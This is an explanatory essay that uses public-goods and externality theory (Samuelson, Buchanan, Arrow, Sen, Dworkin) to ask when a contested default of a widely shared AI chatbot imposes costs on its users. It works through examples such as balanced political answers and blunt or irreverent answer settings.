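# When a Contested Default of a Shared AI Model Counts as an Externality

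## What a shared model and its defaults are, and the economics needed to judge them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on AI models, programs that learn how to respond from large amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers. A few companies train the most widely used models, and each model serves a great many people at once. Those people disagree about how it should behave. A common disagreement is whether a chatbot asked about a disputed policy should set out the arguments of both sides or answer from the side the user seems to favour.

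In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. It also publishes the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as its public account of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an example from the version of 29 October 2026. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The approved answer includes both the supporters' view that the ruling is a check on agency power and the critics' expectation of weaker regulation and more lawsuits. The disapproved answer opens with the court's conservative majority making life harder for the agencies. OpenAI's reason, according to Clubic's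 *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French report on the new version, is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

Many users would choose differently. Someone who thinks one camp is wrong about the ruling may find the balanced answer misleading, and the Democrat in the example may have wanted the other answer.

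A *shared model* is one that serves many users at once. Its *default* is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. The *provider* is the company that trains or runs the model and sets its defaults. A provider's choice of default can reach a sizeable part of humanity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, puts the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same figure for ChatGPT alone, so it is unclear whether the total includes people who use only OpenAI's other products. Either way, if one user in a hundred dislikes a default, that is about 12 million people.

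### Where defaults come from, and who can change them

Training determines most of a model's default behaviour. It produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights*, and the same file generates the answers to all users. A user of ChatGPT cannot change this file. The provider does not fully control the result of training either, so some defaults are ones that nobody chose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind a change in the company's rules, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and can never cover every situation that comes up in use.

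The provider's written rules give training its target. OpenAI sorts these rules by who may override them. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia article, lists five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A developer here is a business or programmer who builds a product on OpenAI's models. Neither developers nor users can override a root or system rule, and OpenAI reserves these mostly for prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build a bomb. The rest are defaults, and they differ in how easily they give way:

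- A user-level default, such as objectivity, holds until someone explicitly asks for something else.
- A guideline-level default, such as tone, can shift on a hint. A person who writes casually may get casual answers without asking.

The committed Democrat therefore gets both sides, because a remark about party membership is only a hint, which is not enough to change a user-level default. OpenAI wants any change of factual stance to be visible to the user, and an explicit request makes it visible.

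The October 2026 revision kept this arrangement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, so that style could adapt to what people prefer, but kept objectivity as a strong default. The provider can still move the boundary between fixed and changeable rules when it wants to. In the same revision, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level down to user level, a change thezvi regretted.

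Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. According to thezvi, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. A reader who wants to know how a model will handle a particular question may find a rule easier to check than a description of character.

The provider, or the business deploying the model, can also begin a conversation with instructions that the user normally never sees. OpenAI calls its own instructions system messages and has promised never to use them to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The promise covers OpenAI's own products, but developers may ask for a particular perspective, as Newsroom America reports. A magazine with a declared outlook could therefore run a partisan assistant on the same model that gives balanced answers in ChatGPT.

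The user's own settings come last. ChatGPT offers custom instructions, which are standing requests that apply across conversations, and memory, which carries over what the user said earlier. OpenAI treats both as features of the product, separate from the model. Changing them affects only the user's own account. This fits an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company committed to letting people customise the tool as far as safety and feasibility allow.

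A provider can also change a default for one group of users but not another. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made the GPT-6 model in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and for those who had not signed in. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's notices, records that the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. A free user who liked the longer answers could ask for them again. The effort this takes is a *switching cost*. It is usually small for tone, but no amount of effort lets a user change a root-level rule.

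### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as with bread. It is *excludable* if the supplier can keep people from using it, as a cinema does with tickets. Bread is both, which makes it a private good. A *public good* is neither. National defence, for example, protects one more resident without protecting the others less, and the army cannot exclude a single house from that protection. A *club good* is excludable but not rival, at least until it gets crowded. The name comes from the theory of clubs that the economist James Buchanan published in 1965.

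Few goods fit these categories exactly. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of his 1968 book *The Demand and Supply of Public Goods*, Buchanan remarks that, strictly speaking, no good meets the definition of a pure public good, and that even defence only comes close.

In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) apply the scheme to large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and class them as quasi-public goods because one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per person until congestion sets in, and its owner can restrict access. This description is reasonable for a model as a whole but too coarse for a dispute about defaults, because a "model" in this sense includes several goods with different properties.

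| Good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | No. Copies are as good as the original | Yes, until it publishes the file | Club good; close to a public good once published |
| Computing capacity | Yes, when the machines are busy | Yes, through accounts, prices and usage limits | Private good when busy, club good when there is slack |
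| A default that all users get | No | It can keep out non-users, but cannot spare a user the default | Club good |
| A setting that each user picks | Yes. An account has one value of the setting at a time | Yes. Only the account holder chooses | Private good |

The first two rows differ even though the weights are useless without machines to run them on. Meta and Alibaba have released the weights of their Llama and Qwen models, and one more download leaves no less for anyone else. Running a model, however, takes up machine capacity that others could use. Even paying ChatGPT subscribers have message limits for GPT-6, and Releasebot notes that the service can switch them to another model when they reach those limits. The limits suggest that capacity is scarce, since a provider would otherwise have little reason to ration it.

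The good in the last row is the tone of *my* answers, so the row holds even though my choosing a terse tone does not stop anyone else from choosing one. Buchanan likewise defines the good in his bread example as "your bread" and observes that nobody else places any value on it.

### Samuelson's condition

Suppose the provider fixes a default so firmly that no user can change it. Let *x* stand for its level, for example the share of a political answer that goes to the side the user disagrees with. With an ordinary private good, the amounts that *n* people consume add up to the total supply:

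x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X

With the fixed default, everyone consumes the same amount:

x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = x

A user who wants less of a shared default cannot take less of it. The provider can exclude people by closing their accounts or charging for access, and users can leave, but either way they lose the whole service along with the one feature they disliked. Among people who keep using the service, the default behaves like a public good.

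Equal amounts need not be worth the same to everyone. Buchanan gives the example of a fire station that is nearer to A's house than to B's. Both share the same station, but A is better protected, so B will value it less even if they have identical tastes and incomes. Similarly, someone who only asks a chatbot about cooking gets almost nothing, good or bad, from its political default. Buchanan concludes that it is hard to distinguish differences in taste from differences in the service people actually receive. If one group of users complains about a default more than another, the two groups may want different things, or the first may encounter the default more often.

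What level of *x* is best? The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954. Write vᵢ(x) for what the default is worth to user *i* in money and c(x) for the cost of supplying it. The best level makes the total value minus the cost as large as possible, and at that level (setting aside extreme cases, where the best *x* is all or nothing)

v₁′(x) + v₂′(x) + … + vₙ′(x) = c′(x)

Each term on the left is a user's *marginal value*, which is what a little more *x* is worth to that user. The right-hand side is the marginal cost. For bread, each buyer's own marginal value should equal the marginal cost, because a loaf feeds one household. One unit of a shared good serves everybody, so the users' marginal values are added together. Suppose three users would pay 5, 3 and 1 cents for one more round of fact-checking behind every answer, which costs 8 cents in total. None of them would buy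 it alone, but it is worth having because together they would pay 9 cents.

Everybody wants more accuracy, but with a contested default some users want more of *x* and others want less, so their marginal values have opposite signs. Moving the default costs the provider little when it is already retraining the model. If the marginal cost is roughly zero, the condition requires the marginal values to sum to roughly zero.

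Suppose again that three users would like the opposing side to get 50, 30 and 10 per cent of an answer. If each user's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, and all three care equally, the best single default is the average, 30 per cent. At that level, the first user still wants more and the third still wants less, but their marginal values cancel. If the third user cared twice as much as the others, the best level would fall to 25 per cent.

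Two of the three users are unhappy with the 30 per cent default even though it is the best one available, so discontent alone is not evidence that a provider chose badly. Complaints from both directions are not evidence that it chose well, either. At 20 per cent, which is too low, the first user would still want more and the third would still want less.

When users can easily set *x* for themselves, the same formula applies, but each account has its own *x*, and everyone except its owner places a marginal value of zero on it (so long as nobody minds what other people read). Buchanan describes this as adding a string of zeros to a single positive value. Each user chooses 50, 30 or 10 per cent, and the compromise is needed only for people who never change the setting.

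### Externalities, real and pecuniary

In the everyday economic sense, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that one party's act brings to another who had no say in it and is neither paid nor charged for it. The textbook case is factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. The formal definition is stricter, and it affects which disputes over defaults qualify.

Economists also distinguish *real* effects from *pecuniary* ones. A real effect directly changes what another person receives or suffers, as the smoke does. A pecuniary effect works only through prices or through what the market offers. Suppose a rush of new customers slows a chatbot down. This is a real effect, because existing customers lose time that no one else gains. If the rush leads the provider to raise its price instead, the effect is pecuniary, because the provider receives the extra money that existing customers pay.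 In a competitive market such gains and losses cancel, so economists do not usually count pecuniary effects as waste. They are less certain to cancel when there are only a few providers.

People can also lose a product because too few others want it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT, citing their limited usage, according to Releasebot's copy of the notice. The people who still preferred those models lost them largely because too few others did. Their loss counts as pecuniary because it reached them through what the market offers.

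Real effects have three standard remedies. In *bargaining*, those who gain from an act and those who lose by it agree that one side will pay the other to change what it does. *Pricing* imposes a charge equal to the harm the act does to others, so that whoever acts has to take that harm into account. *Separation* gives users their own settings, versions or models, so that one user's choice does not bind another.

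## How to tell an externality from a disagreement

Bargaining, pricing and separation are remedies for a cost that one person's act brings to another. People can also lose from a default when no other user has done anything to them. Suppose that Maya, Tom and Lena use the same chatbot, and that its provider must choose between a frank default, which criticises a user's work bluntly, and a reserved one, which softens the criticism. None of the three can change the setting afterwards. Compared with the reserved default, the frank one is worth this much to them, in dollars a month:

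| Maya | Tom | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −3 | −2 | +1 |

The total is positive, so a provider that wanted to maximize total value would choose the frank default. Tom and Lena would then be 5 dollars a month worse off together than under the reserved one. But no one's use affects anyone else. Maya's conversations do not slow theirs down, and they never see what she writes. They dislike getting blunt answers themselves but do not mind her getting them.

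Whether those 5 dollars are an external cost depends on what an externality is, and economists have never fully agreed on that.

### An activity under someone else's control

Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, remarked that rigorous definitions were hard to find, although much of the theory of economic policy rested on the concept. They proposed their own. An externality is present when

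uᴬ = uᴬ(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ, Y₁)

Here uᴬ is person A's utility, meaning how well off A is by A's own standards. X₁ to Xₘ are activities that A controls, and Y₁ is an activity that another person, B, controls. Berta (2017) writes in *On the definition of externality as a missing market* that they were the first to include A's lack of control over Y₁ in the definition.

The formula is broad enough to cover B's chimney smoke, flower beds and choice of curtains, so Buchanan and Stubblebine narrowed it in steps. An externality is *potentially relevant* if it makes A want B to do more or less of the activity, which gives A a reason to offer money, argue or seek an agreement. It is *Pareto-relevant* if B could change the activity so that A is better off and B is no worse off, counting any compensation A pays.

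Suppose B plays loud music for *y* hours, which is worth 10*y* − *y*² dollars to B, and each hour costs A, who lives next door, 4 dollars. Left alone, B plays for 5 hours, because playing longer would add nothing to B's benefit. Stopping after 3 hours would cost B 4 dollars and save A 8, so both would gain if A paid B between 4 and 8 dollars to do so. The externality is therefore Pareto-relevant at 5 hours but not at 3, where a further cut would cost B at least as much as it saved A. At 3 hours the noise still costs A 12 dollars, and A would like less of it.

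Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that external effects can remain when no further gains are possible, and that finding one is not enough to justify intervention. The economics blog Knowledge Problem illustrates this with a beneficial externality. A passer-by enjoys a neighbour's front garden and would pay 20 dollars for more flowers. The externality is Pareto-relevant if the gardener would plant more for that money. If the gardener has already planted so much that 20 dollars would not lead to any more planting, the payment only moves money from one neighbour to the other.

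Both examples need someone who acts and someone who feels the effect. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, explains that Buchanan and Stubblebine criticized Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 book was the most influential work on external costs, because they thought his approach concentrated on the acting party and neglected the other party to the bargain.

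In the chatbot example, it is easy to say who feels the effect but harder to say who B is. The provider controls the default, not Maya, Tom or Lena. If we read the formula literally, the provider is B, and Tom suffers an externality from the company that serves him. On the same reading, a bus company imposes an externality on every passenger who dislikes the colour of the seats.

### An effect without a market

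Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, instead defined an externality as an effect on people's welfare for which no market exists. He started from the standard economic theorem that perfect competition leads to an efficient outcome if there is a market for everything that affects people's welfare.

He reached this by relabelling goods. When B plays music that two neighbours can hear, Arrow would count three products: music for B, music for one neighbour and music for the other. With *n* people and *m* goods there are n × n × m such products, each with its own price. The price is positive for someone who enjoys B's music and negative for someone who minds it. Write pⱼᵢₖ for the price that person *j* attaches to person *i*'s use of good *k*, and qₖ for the ordinary price of that good. Efficiency then requires

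p₁ᵢₖ + p₂ᵢₖ + … + pₙᵢₖ = qₖ

This is close to Samuelson's condition for a public good, as Arrow pointed out. If people could trade all these products, externalities would be ordinary commodities and the usual results about competition would hold.

Arrow gave two main reasons why the markets are usually missing in practice. A seller may be unable to exclude people who do not pay, as with clean air. Each relabelled product also has exactly one buyer and one seller, so no competition sets its price.

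Arrow also described a market that is missing because the most any buyer would pay is less than the least any seller would accept. He did not regard this by itself as a sign of inefficiency, though he thought it usually resulted from failures in related markets. The chatbot example fits this description well. Tom and Lena would pay at most 5 dollars a month between them for the reserved default, and Maya would want at least 6 to give up the frank one, so nothing is wasted when they don't trade.

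Arrow's account differs from Buchanan and Stubblebine's once the parties strike a deal. In the music example, Buchanan and Stubblebine would say that A still suffers an external effect after paying B to stop at 3 hours. Arrow would say that the effect now has a price and is no longer an externality. Berta cites the economist Andreas Papandreou's remark that a "market for externalities" is a contradiction in terms, because there can be a market or an externality but not both. The everyday definition of an externality, an effect that is "neither paid nor charged for", is consistent with Arrow's account here.

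### Why the choice of definition matters

Economists complained for decades about the definition of an externality. Tibor Scitovsky called the existing definitions few and unsatisfactory in the 1950s. Arrow still could not find a clear general one in 1969, seven years after Buchanan and Stubblebine had offered theirs. In a 1975 textbook that Berta quotes, William Baumol and Wallace Oates made much the same complaint and added that definitions are ultimately a matter of taste and convenience.

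The definitions differ enough to change whether Tom and Lena's case counts as an externality. AIER's *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?* quotes George Stigler's definition of an externality as an effect on a person "who was not a party to the decision". Tom and Lena took no part in the provider's decision, so by this definition they suffer an externality. Harvey Rosen's definition, which the encyclopedia entry *Externalities* prefers, requires the effect to be direct and to fall outside the market mechanism. Tom and Lena get the default as part of a service they chose to use, so it probably isn't an externality by Rosen's definition.

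Economists have had a similar argument about barter. Berta reports that some general equilibrium theorists counted barter as an externality because it also makes one person's welfare depend directly on another's choices. Berta objects that people who barter choose and control what they exchange. If barter counts, "externality" means only that people's lives affect one another. The objection is weaker for a fixed default, which Tom cannot negotiate. It still has some force because he can decline the whole service, as he can decline a car that comes in only one colour. If every unwelcome feature of a product were an externality, the term would no longer distinguish pollution from bad design.

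### Serving the operator and serving society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply the concept of an externality to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment* if it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities, which they define as effects on others who have not agreed to them and are not compensated by the beneficiary.

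One example is a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The developer learns that it is making users more politically polarised but leaves it running. The system does what the developer wants, but the polarisation harms society.

Korinek and Balwit treat disagreement separately. Suppose everyone ranks option A above B and C, but people are split between B and C. A socially aligned system must not choose B or C when A is available, but society's preferences don't determine the choice between B and C. Korinek and Balwit call this a partial ordering. They would count near-universal agreement as a social preference, but two users against one falls far short of that. By their standard, neither the frank nor the reserved default is socially misaligned. They expect such choices to remain contentious whatever is decided, and they leave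 it to governance to settle them.

Their framework is harder to apply when one system has many operators. They call whoever creates, runs and controls a system the "operator", but acknowledge that these could be different parties. With a shared chatbot they usually are, because the provider sets the default and the users give the system its tasks. Maya and Tom are both operators in the sense that they give instructions, but the frank default serves Maya's goals and frustrates Tom's. The framework distinguishes operators from everyone else, so it does not capture a conflict between two operators, and a further test has to compare the users with each other.

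### Four questions

The test below is this report's own, but it draws on earlier work. It takes from Buchanan and Stubblebine the idea of an activity under someone else's control, and from Arrow a doubt about how much of what people care about should count. It concerns a user with a complaint and another user whose conduct might have caused it.

1. If the other user vanished and the default stayed fixed, would the complainant be better off?
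2. If not, would she be better off once the default could adjust?
3. Would her own copy of the model, with her own settings, end the cost?
4. Would she bear the cost if she never learned of the other person's use?

In question 1, the default, the price and the rest of the service stay fixed, because otherwise the answer would also reflect the revenue that the provider loses when a customer disappears. In question 2, the provider may reconsider both the default and which products to offer. In question 3, the copy runs on its own machines. "The other user" can be a group, because one person among a billion will rarely make a measurable difference.

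| Result | 1. Better off without the other user, default fixed? | 2. If not, once the default can adjust? | 3. Would her own copy end the cost? | 4. Would she bear it without knowing of the use? | Externality between users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm outside the model | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effects through the default itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the channel |
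| Objection to others' use | Yes | Not needed | No | No | Disputed |
| Pure disagreement | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Crowding is the simplest case. Someone else's long jobs slow down a user's answers, and a private copy of the model on separate machines would solve the problem. A private copy would not help if someone swindled her with a convincing letter written by the chatbot. The letter harms her whether or not she learns how the swindler wrote it.

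Effects through the default take longer to appear. Suppose many users give high ratings to flattering answers and the provider trains its next model on those ratings. If these users vanished today, she would keep getting the same flattery until the provider retrained the model, because its weights would not change before then. The table entry is "depends" because users can influence a default in several ways. The effect is real if their ratings make her answers worse, but pecuniary if a milder chatbot disappears because too few people want it.

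Question 4 covers people who object to what a chatbot does for somebody else, such as writing jokes about their religion for a stranger. It would not affect them if they never heard of it. This is still an externality under Buchanan and Stubblebine's formula, because the objector's utility depends on the stranger's activity. Arrow noted that people spend money supporting laws against private conduct that has no direct effect on them, and asked whether the concept must extend to "all matters that an individual cares about". He also considered excluding some of these preferences, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, as infringements of other people's freedom, but left the matter open. Philosophers and economists call such preferences *meddlesome*. The test identifies them but does not determine how much weight they deserve.

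Many real complaints involve more than one of these problems. A parent may dislike the frank default in her own conversations and also object to her neighbour's children getting it. The four questions then have to be asked about each part separately, because a setting that fixed the parent's own chatbot would not change what the children get.

### The test applied to Maya, Tom and Lena

In Tom's complaint, Maya is the other user. If Maya vanished and the default stayed frank, Tom would gain nothing, so the answer to question 1 is no. His own copy with a reserved setting would solve his problem, which he has whether or not he knows that Maya exists. Only question 2 remains, and its answer depends on how the provider makes decisions.

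Suppose the provider picks whichever default has the higher total value. Without Maya, the frank default is worth −3 − 2 = −5, so the provider would switch, and Tom and Lena would be better off by $3 and $2. Tom's loss then comes through the default itself, because the provider counts Maya's preferences when choosing it. This is known as a *participation externality*. It is still not Pareto-relevant if the only alternative is the reserved default, because Tom and Lena cannot offer Maya enough to compensate her for the change.

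If the provider instead chose the frank default on principle and would keep it regardless of who signed up, Maya's departure would change nothing, and Tom would have a pure disagreement with the provider. The values, the default, Tom's 3 dollars and Lena's 2 are the same in both cases, which differ only in how the provider decides.

Outsiders therefore cannot always classify a dispute by looking at the default and the people who dislike it. They need to know what would make the provider change the default, and providers rarely publish that in full. OpenAI's rules give some indication, since they let users' preferences shape the model's style more readily than its objectivity. A complaint about tone is more likely to involve other users' preferences, while a complaint about political balance looks more like a disagreement with OpenAI. This is only a presumption, since a company can also adopt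 a principle because its customers like it.

### Being outvoted as an external cost

Some economists would reject the "no" in the last row of the table. In *The Calculus of Consent*, their 1962 book on choosing political rules, Buchanan and Tullock define external costs as those a person expects to bear because of others' actions over which he has no direct control. These actions include group decisions that go against him. They compare a factory whose smoke soils a man's laundry with a tax that he unwillingly pays for services in another district. In their view, the tax is just as external to his own calculations as the smoke.

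Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* puts this into a formula. For a person *i* in a group of *N* people,

Cᵢ = f(Nₐ)

where Cᵢ is the external cost that person *i* expects and Nₐ is the number of people who must agree before the group acts. If any one member can commit the group, the cost is high. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which anyone can order repairs to his own street at the expense of all taxpayers, and the town ends up spending far too much on streets. As more people have to agree, the expected cost falls. It reaches zero only when everyone must agree, because nobody would consent to an uncompensated loss.

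Reaching agreement also has costs. These decision-making costs rise with Nₐ, and they rise steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for a larger share of the gains. A rational person would want the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* grants that letting one person decide for everybody minimizes decision-making costs, but that person may decide against the others' interests.

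A provider that sets a default alone resembles this single decider. If it chooses the frank default, Tom and Lena together bear an external cost of 5 dollars. If the three users voted instead, the reserved default would win by two to one, and Maya would bear an external cost of 6 dollars. Requiring unanimity could work among three people, because Maya could pay Tom 3.25 dollars and Lena 2.25 dollars to accept the frank default, and all of them would gain. Nobody could arrange such a deal among a billion users.

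On Buchanan and Tullock's usage, every contested default that users cannot change imposes an external cost, and so does every alternative to it, unless the winners compensate the losers. This position is coherent, and it recognizes something the narrower definition leaves out, that Tom's 3 dollars are as real a loss to him as 3 dollars' worth of soiled washing. But if we accept it, a complainant cannot show that a default is wrong just by showing that it has external costs. The complainant has to show that those costs are larger than the external costs of the alternative, and in this example they are smaller. Buchanan and Tullock would agree, since they state that a collective decision can impose external costs without being inefficient, and that the lowest attainable level of these costs is seldom zero.

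Their view also bears on who should decide. The colour of a colleague's car, one of their examples, may affect you slightly, but you would probably rather leave the choice to your colleague than submit your own car to a joint decision. Red underwear affects nobody else. If each user can easily set a chatbot's tone, one user's choice hardly affects anyone else, and the provider has little reason to impose one tone on everyone. If the provider cannot offer a choice, the task is to find a way of deciding that keeps the combined costs low.

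The comparison with taxation is weaker in one respect, because Tom can leave more easily than a taxpayer can. If the chatbot with the reserved default is worth only 2 dollars a month more to him than his next best option, he will leave when the provider chooses the frank default, and lose 2 dollars a month instead of 3. He can lose all 3 dollars only if he has no good alternative, so the cost of being outvoted depends partly on competition between providers.

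There is also a practical reason to reserve the word "externality" for the narrower sense. A charge on smoke gives the factory a reason to emit less, so the laundry gets cleaner, but a charge on each of Maya's messages would lead her to send fewer, and Tom would still get blunt criticism of his work.

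## Objecting to what other people's assistants say

Unlike Tom, who disliked the blunt answers he got, Ruth has no complaint about her own chatbot's answers. She is devout, and her chatbot does not joke about religion because she has never asked it to. But a stranger, Dan, has turned on an irreverent setting, and his chatbot often jokes about religion. Ruth never sees the jokes, but she minds that Dan gets them.

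A meddlesome preference like Ruth's is enough to create an externality under Buchanan and Stubblebine's definition, whatever her reasons. If she would pay 50 cents a month to have the setting off, and Dan would accept 30 cents to give it up, the externality is also Pareto-relevant, as it was with the loud music.

On a shared model, small objections can add up to a large sum. Suppose 100,000 people use a setting that lets the assistant tell irreverent jokes, and each values it at 3 dollars a month, for a total of 300,000 dollars. If 10 million other people would each pay 5 cents a month to be rid of it, their objections total 500,000 dollars, and a provider that maximized total value would remove the setting. If only 5 million people objected, the total would be 250,000 dollars and the provider would keep the setting, so users' access to it depends on how many strangers disapprove of the jokes.

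In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) took up a common complaint that majority rule is illiberal because it can override personal choices. He wrote that society should let you sleep on your belly even if most of the community is "nosey" enough to want you on your back, and let you have pink walls even if most people want them white. He then showed that even a very weak version of this freedom conflicts with the Pareto principle, which economists seldom question.

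### Prude, Lewd and one book

That principle is the *Pareto principle*, under which an option that everyone prefers to another is better for society. Sen's condition of liberty is *minimal liberalism*. *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2019) defines it as the condition that at least two people each have at least one pair of options for which their own ranking becomes society's ranking. Sen proved that with three or more options, and no limits on what people may consistently prefer, no rule can satisfy both conditions and always avoid a circular ranking.

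His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. They rank the three options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude's middle choice looks odd. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version by the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which Prude thinks reading the book himself is less dangerous than letting Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

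1. Compare "Lewd reads it" with "nobody reads it". The two differ only in what Lewd reads, so Lewd decides, and "Lewd reads it" is better.
2. Compare "nobody reads it" with "Prude reads it". Here Prude decides, and "nobody reads it" is better.
3. It should follow that "Lewd reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
4. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the opposite is true.

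Whichever option society picks, one of the two principles makes another option better.

The irreverent setting can take the place of the book. Suppose the provider is testing it and will allow it in at most one of the two accounts. Ruth would like it off in both, but she would rather put up with the jokes herself than have Dan exposed to them. Dan would enjoy the jokes, but he would enjoy Ruth's shock at them even more. If each controls their own account, Ruth leaves the setting off and Dan turns it on, even though both would prefer to have it on in Ruth's account and off in Dan's.

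The problem remains even if Ruth and Dan describe the options differently, as when Ruth sees blasphemy where Dan sees a joke. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people understand the same events differently.

Saari and Petron think Sen's cycle shows the harm that each person's choice does to someone else, and that most readers of Sen have focused on the wrong person. They say a choice creates a *strong negative externality* if another person ranks the two options in the opposite order, with at least one other option in between. Lewd's choice to read the book creates one for Prude, who ranks "nobody reads it" best and "Lewd reads it" worst. Prude's refusal to read it creates one for Lewd. Saari and Petron prove that everyone suffers at least one such externality in every cycle of this kind, and that the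 cycles disappear if people may decide only when their choice creates none.

The proof is sound, but the remedy is hard to accept as a rule for chatbots, since Dan would lose the right to his own setting because Ruth objects to it. Whether her objection counts as "strong" also depends on which options are available. If the provider stopped offering Ruth the setting, the middle option would vanish and her objection would no longer be strong, although she would mind Dan's jokes as much as before.

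### Trading the rights

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested another way out, which is to let people give up their rights when everyone would gain. Chang (2000) defends this proposal in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Ruth and Dan could sign a contract under which she turns the setting on and he leaves it off. Each has a right over their own account and uses it to get something they want more. Chang cites Russell Hardin, who thought Sen was plainly wrong to call this outcome illiberal, because the rights to exchange and make contracts are among the most important that liberals defend.

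One of Sen's several answers was that the contract would be hard to enforce, because Lewd could not make sure that Prude read the book. Ruth could likewise turn the setting on and never open the chatbot. Chang replies that this makes the trade difficult but not undesirable, and Sen conceded the point. Sen also objected that under Gibbard's scheme personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle when the two conflict. Chang points out that this happens only when the rights holders care more about each other's conduct than about their own.

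Sen's most interesting answer was that the two might not want to trade, since people who "attach some importance to minding their own business" may refuse the contract even if it would make them happier. Chang responds that in that case they do not both prefer the trade, all things considered, so the Pareto principle has nothing to override. Sen could avoid this only by defining the principle in terms of happiness instead of choice, and Chang sees little moral force in a benefit that the supposed beneficiaries turn down.

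Chang seems right about the logic, but Sen's answer still matters to anyone adding up objections. Ruth may feel distress worth 50 cents a month and also believe that Dan's account is none of her business. A provider that measured her distress and acted on it would be using her feelings in a way she rejects.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) added that comparing the strength of people's preferences cannot settle the paradox. Dan has a claim to decide about his own account because it is his, whether or not he cares about it more than Ruth does. Sen wanted liberty and unanimity to limit each other, with priorities that take account of the trade-offs people would endorse.

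Gibbard's solution lets Ruth offer Dan something in return for turning the setting off, but it does not let her demand that he do so.

### Reasons to leave such preferences out

John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason in *On Liberty* in 1859. Chang quotes his rule that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, not because its members think his conduct unwise or wrong. If distress at the mere thought of Dan's jokes counted as harm, the rule would protect almost nothing, since any conduct can distress someone. A provider that withdraws a setting does not exercise power over Dan as a law would, because he can go elsewhere, so the rule is easier to apply to a government that orders every provider to withdraw the setting.

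The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, which are for your own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external* ones, which are about what other people get. His example was a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin wanted to leave external preferences out when adding up welfare, even kind ones. Otherwise, he argued, a person's chance of getting what he wants would depend partly on how much others respect his way of life.

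Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of "double counting". H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them looks more like "undercounting", because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what it should prove, and Dworkin later said he had meant it only as a summary. His fuller argument was about consistency. People add up everyone's wishes because they think everyone counts equally, so they have a reason to reject a Nazi's wish that some people should count for less.

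This works well against the Nazi but less well against Ruth, who may think that Dan's wishes matter as much as anyone's but that his jokes are still wrong. Dworkin would exclude her preference anyway, because it comes from a moral view that competes with weighing everyone's wishes equally. Chang notes that the same reasoning excludes many egalitarian views too, and that you can count opinions you think are false without contradicting yourself. He still finds the practice awkward, because it makes you partly a "political pollster" who may have to sacrifice some people's own interests to popular views you consider baseless.

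The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded much less. He left out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Dan's pleasure in Ruth's shock would not count, but her wish to protect him from the jokes still would. This resolves the paradox, because without his malice Dan wants the setting for himself, so the two no longer agree on giving it to Ruth. Excluding only antisocial preferences does not settle the ordinary case, in which 10 million well-meaning people would like Dan's jokes to stop. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, which settles that case too.

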